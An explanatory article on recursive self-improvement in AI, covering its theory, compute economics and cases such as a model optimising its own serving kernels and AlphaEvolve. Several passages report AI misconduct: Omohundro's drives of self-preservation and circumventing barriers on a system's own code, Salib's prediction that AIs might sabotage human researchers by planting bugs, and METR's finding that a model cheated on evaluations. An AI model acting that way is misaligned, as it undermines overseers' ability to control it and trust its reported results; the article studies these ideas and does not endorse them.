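# AI models that use their first computing time to improve themselves, and why it matters for cyber-capable systems

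## What recursive self-improvement is and what a deployed model can change

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each improvement to an AI system makes it better at producing the next one. The idea is about as old as AI research, but it was only theory for decades, until language models could do the kind of engineering work that produces a model's software, tools and training methods. A company that has just trained such a model can rent it out immediately or use its first compute (the chip processing needed to run it) to improve the systems behind it and the models that will follow. This choice matters especially for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, since a sudden rise in that ability would leave defenders little time to prepare.

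### From training to agents

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer has the network predict enormous amounts of text, one word fragment at a time, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model.

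Running the finished model is called inference. The chips pass the text so far through the frozen weights, produce one more fragment, add it to the text and start again. When a user points out a mistake, the correction is added to the text, but the weights stay the same. The same mistake can therefore come back in a new conversation, which starts without that text.

On its own, a deployed model could not improve anything about itself. The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that gives it the means to do so. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules in the scaffold. If the job is to fix a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The scaffold executes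 the command and adds the output to the text, then the model reads it and writes the next command. This loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it. A model inside such a loop is an agent. If the agent has access to its developer's code and chips, the bug it is fixing can be in the program that runs the agent.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need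 ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A few years earlier, Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had required only that the machine be "good enough" to design a better one. That version suits present-day models, which are strong at some parts of the work and weak at others. In both versions, Good assumed without defending it that better designers would find improvements at least as fast as improvements became harder to find. Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers later made a similar assumption explicit. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis is false, a machine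 may design a better one and the series of improvements may still die out.

The other founding term, "seed AI", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a mailing-list post, describes a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent something like nanotechnology. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is more cautious. It argues that self-improvement takes off only once a fairly intelligent system exists, so self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that human programmers do nearly all of the improving in the early stages.

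Today's models are not seed AIs in this sense. The LessWrong forum entry *Recursive self improvement* lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder, because they were not built for it. A language model's source code is fairly short. Its ability is in its weights, which no programmer, human or AI, can read and correct line by line. So a deployed model that tries to improve itself works largely on the systems around it and on successor models.

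### Four things a model can improve

A deployed model can improve the software that runs it, including the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each multiplication and the larger ones that decide which chip handles each user's request. OpenAI has used its model GPT-5.6 Sol on its own serving software in this way. These improvements make the model cheaper and faster to run but don't change its answers. A developer can use the savings for longer reasoning or more copies of the agent, which can make the system somewhat more capable. The improved code stays useful until new chips or a new model design make it obsolete.

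Changes to the scaffold can raise ability directly. An agent might write itself a new tool, or a note on why an earlier attempt failed, and then complete a task it could not complete before, with the same weights. The gain lasts, but it is usually narrow. A tool for searching log files, for example, helps mainly with tasks that involve log files. Chen and colleagues observe that scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely, and because they are ordinary text and code, people can inspect them and the next model can inherit them. Mistakes accumulate too, and a corrupted procedure in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it.

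An agent can also improve its own weights. It generates practice problems and solutions, or grades its own attempts, and a training run on that material produces an altered model. This mainly improves ability, and the gain carries into every later conversation, though its size depends on how well the grading separates good attempts from bad ones. Training can also save money by teaching the model when to stop reasoning about an easy question. A variant called test-time training adjusts the weights while the model is in use, and those adjustments typically last for one session.

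Work on a successor can improve cost, speed and ability together, because the developer can change everything in a new model. The agent writes training code, prepares data or runs experiments, and the result lasts as long as later models build on it. However, the benefit comes only once the new model exists, and the agent that did the work is no better than before. Yampolskiy argues that this can still count as self-improvement, because a recursive process would replace most of the system's code from one generation to the next anyway, so the system is in effect building a different one that pursues the same goals better.

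### The recursion test

Much of this work is self-optimisation, meaning that a model improves the system it is part of. Such a gain is recursive only if it makes the next improvement easier to find.

A model that drafts an essay, criticises the draft and corrects it can produce a better essay, but its weights and scaffold stay the same. It is no better at writing the next essay, so the gain does not count as recursive self-improvement. The gain may even be illusory. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse.

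A model that speeds up the code on its own chips is a harder case. It resembles an example from the older literature, in which an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, is applied to its own source code. Yampolskiy gives illustrative speedups of perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The first two passes combine to about 24 percent, and the gains soon stop because a faster compiler applies the same optimisations as a slower one. Yudkowsky, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, likens this to buying a single bond. Returns compound only when they are reinvested. For example, an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and puts 80 percent of the interest into more bonds has $100,000 × e^(0.04t) after t years, an amount that doubles in about 17 years.

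An AI agent can think of optimisations that nobody programmed into it, so it should be able to speed up code more than a compiler can. The chip's maximum speed still limits it, and until it reaches that limit, running faster mostly gives it the same ideas sooner. Faster chip code alone is therefore self-optimisation with a small recursive component. It becomes more than that if the developer uses the freed compute for research, and the result then depends on what the research finds.

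Training a better programmer passes the test, since programming is part of how the improvement came about. How strongly it passes depends on what was holding progress back. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. If choosing goals is the bottleneck, a successor that only codes better will speed up work that was already fast. Passing once also doesn't guarantee passing the next round. As Yudkowsky wrote in 2002, a first improvement may enable a second without enabling a third.

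Yudkowsky draws a stricter line than this test. In a "weakly self-improving" process, an improver of constant intelligence works on material that grows richer, as human brains did with human culture. In a strong one, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. An agent with frozen weights whose notes help it write better notes would pass the recursion test but still count as weak by Yudkowsky's definition. Weak self-improvement can still matter, given how far human culture advanced while the brain stayed the same.

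### How far people are out of the loop

Writers also disagree about whether RSI must happen without human involvement. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and said in June 2026, "We are not there yet". LessWrong's *Seed AI* likewise describes a system that rewrites its code "without human intervention". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses RSI for any case in which "AI systems help train their successors". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses it even more broadly, for AI that helps speed up AI research. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of RSI in the strict sense, a model that fully trains its successor, at more than 60 percent by the end of 2028.

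People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether RSI has started, because they define it differently. Under the loose definitions, it is already ordinary practice at the leading companies, but under Anthropic's, it had not begun as of June. Yampolskiy took a middle position, calling the work of mixed human-AI teams "indirect" RSI, but he doubted that it was self-improvement at all as long as the human scientists remained unchanged. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes "hard" RSI, in which an AI modifies itself, from "easy" RSI, in which it creates a successor.

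The most useful map comes from Chen and colleagues, who sort the research along two axes. One is what the system improves.

| What improves | Typical work | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | Revising outputs, adapting weights for a session, editing the scaffold | 393 |
| Weights, through training | Learning from data or rewards that the model generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | Building better judges, tests and scoring rules | 318 |
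| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite checks the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the papers describe human-on-the-loop systems. This may not reflect practice inside the leading companies, since the survey covers only what they choose to publish.

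The evaluator has its own row because "better" has no meaning without something that measures it. Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external measure, while open-ended RSI also changes the measure or the machinery of improvement, without any fixed external reference. This distinction can classify a system differently from the recursion test. A model that trains better and better programming models against the same set of coding problems would count as bounded for Chen and colleagues, even though each generation could make the next one easier to build.

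### Cyber capability and the argument in four premises

Cyber capability is the ability to find, exploit or repair vulnerabilities in computer systems. A vulnerability is typically a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a correction that removes it. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but defenders then have to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing and get it installed on every affected machine. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. The model found more than ten thousand serious ones in the first weeks, and Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in defence had moved from finding flaws to patching them.

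The argument that self-improvement would make cyber capability grow faster than people can prepare for has four premises:

1. **Models can improve their own systems.** The improvement may be to the software that runs them, their scaffolds, their weights or their successors.
2. **Developers put the gains back into further improvement.** They could also take them as profit or lower prices, in which case the process stops at self-optimisation.
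3. **The gains compound.** Each round has to make the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. How long a round takes matters as well, a factor that Toby Ord stresses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off.
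4. **The gains carry over to cyber capability faster than defenders adapt.** Toner and colleagues name cyber operations among the fields that a rapid expansion of AI abilities could reach, if no lasting bottleneck gets in the way. The premise also covers the other side of the race, because the same models can help defenders, whose pace depends on how quickly organisations install patches.

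## Why a model's first compute might go to improving itself

Gains can go back into further improvement only if someone spends compute on it instead of on serving paying customers. That might happen for three separate reasons: the improvement can return at least as much as was spent on it, developers are short of both compute and engineers, and a capable enough agent might pursue self-improvement as a means to its other goals. Evidence for one of these reasons is not evidence for the others, though people often conflate them.

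### When the investment pays

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget and spends a fraction f of it on making the system more efficient. The work raises output per unit of compute by a proportion g. If the whole budget would have produced 1 unit of output without the improvement, the remaining 1 − f now produces (1 − f)(1 + g). The investment pays when

(1 − f)(1 + g) > 1, which is the same as f < g/(1 + g).

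For g = 0.25, the limit is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the improvement is worthwhile if it uses less than 20 percent of the compute budget. The limit is below 25 percent because the gain applies only to the remaining compute. A 25 percent gain is realistic. It is equivalent to a 20 percent cut in running costs, which OpenAI reported from its model's work on chip code in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

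The order of the work also matters. The table assumes a budget of 1,000 chip-hours, one task per chip-hour before the improvement, and g = 0.25. Without any improvement, the developer completes 1,000 tasks.

| Chip-hours spent on the improvement | Tasks, if the improvement comes first | Tasks, if it comes after 500 hours of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,075 |
| 100 | 1,125 | 1,000 |
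| 200 | 1,000 | 875 |
| 300 | 875 | 750 |

Each hour of ordinary work done before the improvement reduces the total by a quarter of a task, so waiting until halfway reduces it by 125 tasks in every row. An improvement that takes 100 hours raises the total only if more than 500 hours of budget remain when work on it starts.

The size of the compute budget matters even more than timing. An optimisation that takes 100 chip-hours to find takes that long whether the budget is a thousand chip-hours or a million. With a million, f is 0.0001, and a gain of about 0.01% is enough to break even. A company that serves a model to the whole world should therefore look for improvements that wouldn't be worth finding for someone with an afternoon's work to do.

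Three things weaken the case:

- **The gain is uncertain.** If the attempt has an even chance of failing, and failure leaves the system as it was, the expected gain falls from 25 to 12.5 percent and the limit on f falls from 20 to about 11 percent.
- **The horizon may be short.** If new chips make the improved code obsolete after 40 percent of the remaining work, the average gain is 10 percent and the limit is about 9 percent.
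- **Checking costs compute too.** If testing the change takes 5 percent of the budget, the work of finding it must cost less than 15 percent.

Together they can make the investment not worth making. With an even chance of success and the short horizon, the expected gain is 5 percent and the limit is 4.8 percent. Checking alone takes more than that, so the improvement would be a net loss even if finding it took no compute. An undetected error is worse, because it can make g negative. OpenAI invested heavily in tools that check the chip code its model writes.

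Some improvements can't come first because they depend on information a developer gets only by serving users for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol found imbalances in OpenAI's serving system by analysing real traffic, and the best settings depended on how long users' requests were and how often they repeated earlier text.

### The developer's reason

OpenAI said it put Sol to work on its serving software because demand was growing faster than capacity. The company had a billion active users by July 2026, and it mainly wanted to get more output from the same hardware.

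Engineers are also scarce, and they could not do some of the work by hand. Serving a model involves choosing settings such as how many requests to process together and how to divide the model among chips. OpenAI's engineers had too many combinations to tune systematically, so they relied on rules of thumb until Sol could generate and test settings for each kind of workload. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

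Developers also train their models for this job. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to write chip code in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages it maintains. Sol's skill at speeding up its own software therefore comes partly from OpenAI's choices, and is weak evidence of what a model would do on its own.

This use starts before the model's public release. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that during internal testing, the model's average daily output per active researcher was more than twice the highest level for the previous model. Over six months, the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI cautioned that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

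OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure that also measures effort rather than results.

Another motive is to stay ahead of competitors. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a later model called Astra. Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and said that the jump in productivity had moved some plans forward by about six months. He has a product to promote, but he describes a clear reason for a developer to use a model before selling it, which is that its rivals cannot yet get one as good.

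A developer or a government could decide otherwise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also require the company to have the model in public use for at least 90 days first. A rule that covers only the development of more capable models would still seem to let a company use the new model to make its serving software cheaper to run.

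*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that goes to research on new capabilities. In its example, that research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without limits and 20 percent with them. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much the outcome depends on how a company allocates its compute.

### The agent's own reason

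The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the third reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), long before the models it is now applied to existed. He described self-improvement as a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present in an advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract it. In a talk that year, he argued that an action that improves the system makes it better able to reach its goals "over your entire future history". For example, a chess program that finds a faster way to search for moves will win more games for as long as it runs. This is the investment argument with a very long horizon, and the agent itself makes the investment.

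The argument depends on several conditions. The system must have goals about the future and choose its actions by their expected effect on those goals. It must be able to change itself and to work out that it can. The benefit of the improvement must outweigh the resources it uses. Finally, the improved system must keep pursuing the same goals, because otherwise the improvement would serve different ones.

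Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to tend to improve itself, because the tendency hardly depends on the system's goals. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four such drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He also doubted that designers could block self-improvement, and argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a capable system would treat a barrier around its own code as a problem to solve. Even a built-in aversion to changing itself might fail, because the system could build a separate agent to do the forbidden work.

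The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Another is better technology. His example is a software agent that values more efficient algorithms because they let it run faster on the same hardware. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

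Bostrom was also clearer about when the argument fails. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and if intelligence uses up time or storage, less of it may be better. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom expected an agent to value enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are close to unlimited and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. An agent with a bounded task and a deadline is far from meeting those conditions.

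More recent versions of the claim tend to leave out these qualifications. For example, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

The last premise, that the improved system keeps the same goals, is the weakest. Omohundro expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals would make it behave badly, by its current standards, for the rest of its existence. Bostrom likewise counts preserving one's final goals as a convergent aim.

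Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, drew the opposite conclusion from this caution. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that created it for the same reasons that it threatens people. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand, and his argument needs only systems that act as if they had such states.

Salib's central example is an AI that its makers trained to produce paper clips. Training rewarded it for clips, but it learned to pursue bending metal into the shape of a clip, because bending earned the reward. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to pursue casting. It produces more clips than the first AI, but by the standard of the first AI, which pursues bending, it is a rival that will use up the metal.

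This kind of slippage occurs in real systems. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib argues that an AI would face the same danger if it retrained itself instead of building a rival. Retraining can shift the AI's goals, and the altered version would not change them back, because it would be protecting its new goals. To prevent this, the AI would have to find its own goals among billions of weights, which is much the same problem that human researchers face when they try to make AI safe.

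Salib also argues that understanding the risk looks easier than doing advanced AI research, which in turn looks easier than guaranteeing a successor's goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in order of difficulty, they will see the danger before they can improve themselves and will hold back until they can do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He thinks they might cooperate to slow human researchers down, for instance by planting bugs in their code.

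The argument is a good one against the premise it attacks, but several replies limit how far it reaches.

**Some improvements do not change the model's goals.** Code that performs the same arithmetic faster leaves the weights unchanged. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement", but objects that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a large change in speed might itself produce new goals. The first objection does not apply to software, since Sol rewrote its own chip code without building anything. The second is harder to dismiss for a system running a thousand times faster, but it is weak for a 25 percent gain.

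Exact copies are a less certain case. They have the same goals, but Salib points out that a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" would make the copies competitors, because "I" refers to a different system in each one.

**A model may have no stable goals to protect.** A present-day model pursues whatever task its user sets, so its goals change with the prompt. Such a system has no reason to refuse retraining or to seek it, so this reply weakens Omohundro's argument as much as Salib's.

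**Caution may not be universal.** If only some systems hold back from improving themselves, the others will become more capable, and later generations will descend from them. Salib hopes the cautious systems could coordinate, but this depends on there being few of them or on their ability to inspect one another's code.

**People can improve a model even if it resists.** Developers retrain their models without asking for their agreement. Salib acknowledges that people might use narrow, tool-like systems to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger outside his argument. A model that resisted could still do the work badly, which would force the developer to do more checking.

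If Salib is right, an agent with settled goals would speed up its software and add to its tools long before it risked retraining its weights or building a successor. Faster software also does less than any other kind of improvement to make the next one easier.

### Directed and self-chosen improvement

Improvement is directed when a person picks the target and provides the compute, even if the agent works out every step. It is self-chosen when the agent decides, without being asked, to improve itself so that it can reach some other goal.

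News coverage blurs this distinction because "autonomous" can describe either how an agent's task is chosen or how the agent carries it out. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model, by running the later rounds of its training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt to find suitable training settings, choose the chips, launch the run and verify that it was working. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training and that Sol's job was to adapt them. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol saved useful time, but this was directed improvement because a researcher assigned the task.

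The same goes for the serving software and for Claude's 800 fixes. The developer's reason explains all of these cases without assuming that the model has a drive to improve itself, and the break-even rule explains why developers find the work worth paying for. Omohundro's and Salib's arguments remain predictions about agents that choose their own projects.

Today's models are a poor test of either. AI has kept improving since Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, but people have driven that progress, so it doesn't refute him. In *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement.

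The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice. A coding agent with ten thousand files to convert may well write a faster conversion tool before it starts. Nobody asked for the tool, and the agent is applying the break-even rule on a small scale, much as Omohundro would expect. If the instruction were broader, such as to do as much research as possible on a cluster of chips in a month, the same reasoning could lead the agent to spend the first few days rewriting the software it runs on.

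## Making itself faster and cheaper to run

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-documented case of a model working on the software it runs on. On 29 July 2026, three weeks after releasing the model, OpenAI described Sol's work on four parts of its serving system: the routing of users' requests, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic, the handling of stored intermediate results, and a helper model that predicts the next few words of an answer. None of this changed Sol's own weights, though Sol also ran part of the training of a smaller model, Luna, which did change Luna's weights.

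### How a model answers a request

OpenAI runs many copies of a model and spreads each copy over several chips. For each request, the chips first process the whole prompt in one pass. For every token (a word or part of a word), they compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. The chips store these lists in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. They then generate the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it at each step.

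The chips' arithmetic units are busy while a model reads the prompt, but usually not while it writes the answer. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of writing. The chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Routing, kernels and the cache

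OpenAI routes each request to a site with spare capacity and suitable chips, then to one copy of the model there, and finally divides the work among the chips and their cores. It picks the copy based on how busy each one is, how long the request is and whether the copy's cache already holds part of the text. A bad choice at any step leaves some chips idle while others fall behind. Sol found these imbalances in real traffic, then tested new routing rules and kept adjusting them. OpenAI wrote that this "dramatically reduced" its serving costs but gave no number.

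In an earlier round of this work, OpenAI's coding agent Codex made token generation more than 20 percent faster, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks, whatever the mix of long and short requests. Codex analyzed weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adjusted the split to suit the mix.

Kernels are small programs that each do the arithmetic for one step of the model. Even a fast chip can waste time between steps. If one kernel writes its result to memory and the next reads it straight back, the arithmetic units wait for both transfers. Engineers often fuse two such kernels into one so that the intermediate result stays on the chip. Sol looked for work that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, then rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve customers. This work produced the 20 percent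 cut in serving costs.

Processing many requests together is efficient because the chips fetch the weights once for all of them. But each request needs its own KV cache, which takes up more memory the longer the request is, so fewer long requests can be processed together. The best way to group requests, divide the model among chips and manage the cache therefore differs between workloads such as short questions and long coding sessions. OpenAI published no separate figure for Sol's tuning of these settings either.

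Agents put a special load on the cache because they resend the same instructions and history with every step. OpenAI's scaffold reuses the stored keys and values for the repeated part. This works only if that part stays identical, so the scaffold adds new material at the end and keeps the list of tools in a fixed order. OpenAI doesn't credit Sol with this design.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

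Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity left idle while the chips wait for memory. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, which it can do quickly because it has few weights to fetch. The main model then checks them all in a single pass. This takes roughly as long as writing one token, since the chips fetch the main model's weights only once. The system keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first rejection, and the main model supplies the next one.

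The check compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each proposal. If the main model's probability is at least as high as the draft model's, the proposal passes. If it is lower, the proposal passes with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the draft model's. After a rejection, the main model draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) points out that the resulting text follows the main model's distribution. A poor draft model therefore wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse.

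*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) worked out how much the method gains. Suppose the draft model proposes k tokens and each proposal passes with probability a, independently of the others. The main model always contributes one token. The first proposal adds another with probability a, the second with probability a² because both have to pass, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass of the main model is

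1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a).

For k = 4 and a = 0.80, this comes to 0.672/0.20 = 3.36 tokens. Raising a to 0.87 gives 0.502/0.13 = 3.86 tokens, about 15 percent more.

Those values are an illustration chosen to match the improvement OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not publish the actual acceptance rate or draft length. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its draft model, and raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

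The gain could also have come from a faster draft model. If each proposed token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the main model, a round of four proposals and one check takes 1.20 passes. Cutting the 5 percent to 2 shortens the round to 1.08 passes, which yields 11 percent more tokens in the same time if a stays at 0.80. But a usually falls, because a smaller draft model tends to guess less accurately, and so the search needs many experiments.

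An acceptance rate of 0.87 would be high compared with published results. The PayPal study cites early experiments with rates from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the draft model. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured about 0.52 on mathematics and 0.57 on chat, with a draft model of one billion weights and a main model of seven billion. Acceptance also varied greatly from token to token, so assuming a constant *a* is a simplification.

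Most of the benefit of speculative decoding comes from having a decent draft model at all. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, with an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the technique raises throughput by 66 percent for a model with 70 billion weights and doubles it for one with 405 billion, at the same cost per token. Sol started from a draft model that already worked, so its 15 percent gain came on top of one that people had made.

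### What the two gains add up to

The 20 percent cost cut raises output per dollar by 25 percent. If the draft-model gain is independent of the kernel gain and applies to the whole cost, together they give 1.25 × 1.15 = 1.44 times the output per dollar, which lowers the cost per unit of output by 30 percent.

This estimate is probably a little high, because a better draft model speeds up writing answers but not reading prompts. If writing accounts for 70 percent of the cost, the draft-model gain is worth 10 percent overall and the combined figure falls to 1.38. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out gains from routing and cache settings.

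The day after publishing its engineering account, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20 percent. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the cuts as passing the gains on to customers, though Sol's price stayed the same. A 30 percent saving would cover Terra's cut but fall far short of Luna's. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, another likely reason for the cuts. The new prices are therefore a poor guide to how much Sol achieved.

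### What people supplied

OpenAI chose the goal. According to a post on its forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, the company "tasked GPT-5.6 with optimizing its own runtime efficiency". It also gave Sol access to production traffic, its serving code and chips for experiments. OpenAI's tools for checking the new kernels include FpSan, an open-source program that helps validate their arithmetic.

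The two announcements describe the division of labour between Sol and the engineers slightly differently. The engineering account says Sol rewrote kernels "autonomously". The price-cut announcement also uses that word, but adds that Sol worked "within a human-led process" and that the kernel work "helped reduce" costs by 20 percent. The second version leaves more room for contributions from engineers.

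Checking is especially important with Sol because METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in its test runs. After METR discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate of the longest task Sol could handle, measured by how long the task would take a human, then had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. A model that cheats on ability tests can also cheat on speed tests, for example by writing a kernel that returns a stored answer instead of computing one.

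OpenAI did not publish several things that would help in judging the case:

- the state of the software before Sol started, without which nobody can tell whether the gains were hard to find;
- the compute and staff time that the work took, including failed experiments;
- the dates of the work, and so how much of Sol's early running time went into it.

Under the break-even rule, a 44 percent gain would justify using up to 30 percent of a compute budget to find it. The actual share was probably tiny at OpenAI's scale.

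### The same method at Google and in training software

Google had used a similar loop earlier and described it in more detail. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents an agent that improves programs by a kind of artificial evolution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, with a small, fast model providing many ideas and a larger one providing better ones. The system compiles and scores each new program, stores the best correct ones in a database, and uses them as examples in later prompts. It keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

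AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened overall training time by 1 percent. A 23 percent speed-up saves about 19 percent of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, and no speed-up could have saved more than that. Large gains on single kernels, such as the 32.5 percent AlphaEvolve achieved on a version of the widely used FlashAttention kernel, can therefore have little effect on the total cost. Sol's 20 percent is more impressive because it is a cut in the total cost, though it combines many changes.

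AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute, which is a valuable saving for a company of that size. It also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, it had found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a job that used to take people months.

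With AlphaEvolve, a person has to pick the program and write the evaluator. The main advance in Sol is that it went through production traffic and found some of the waste itself.

InfraRSI applies the idea to the software that trains models, where each experiment occupies several chips and a search can afford only 10 to 20 of them. *Command Once, and Self-Evolve* (2026) describes its five stages. The system records the rules of the task, measures the existing setup, searches for changes, reports the results and applies the best valid version. During the search, a language model suggests new settings and code, while two statistical models predict each candidate's speed and memory use from all the earlier trials. Its developers tested it on four open models:

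| Model in training | Chips | Speed-up | Chip utilisation before | Chip utilisation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 H100 | 1.73× | 25.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 8 H200 | 2.75× | 6.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200 | 1.55× | 29.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 H100 | 1.51× | 8.7% | 13.2% |

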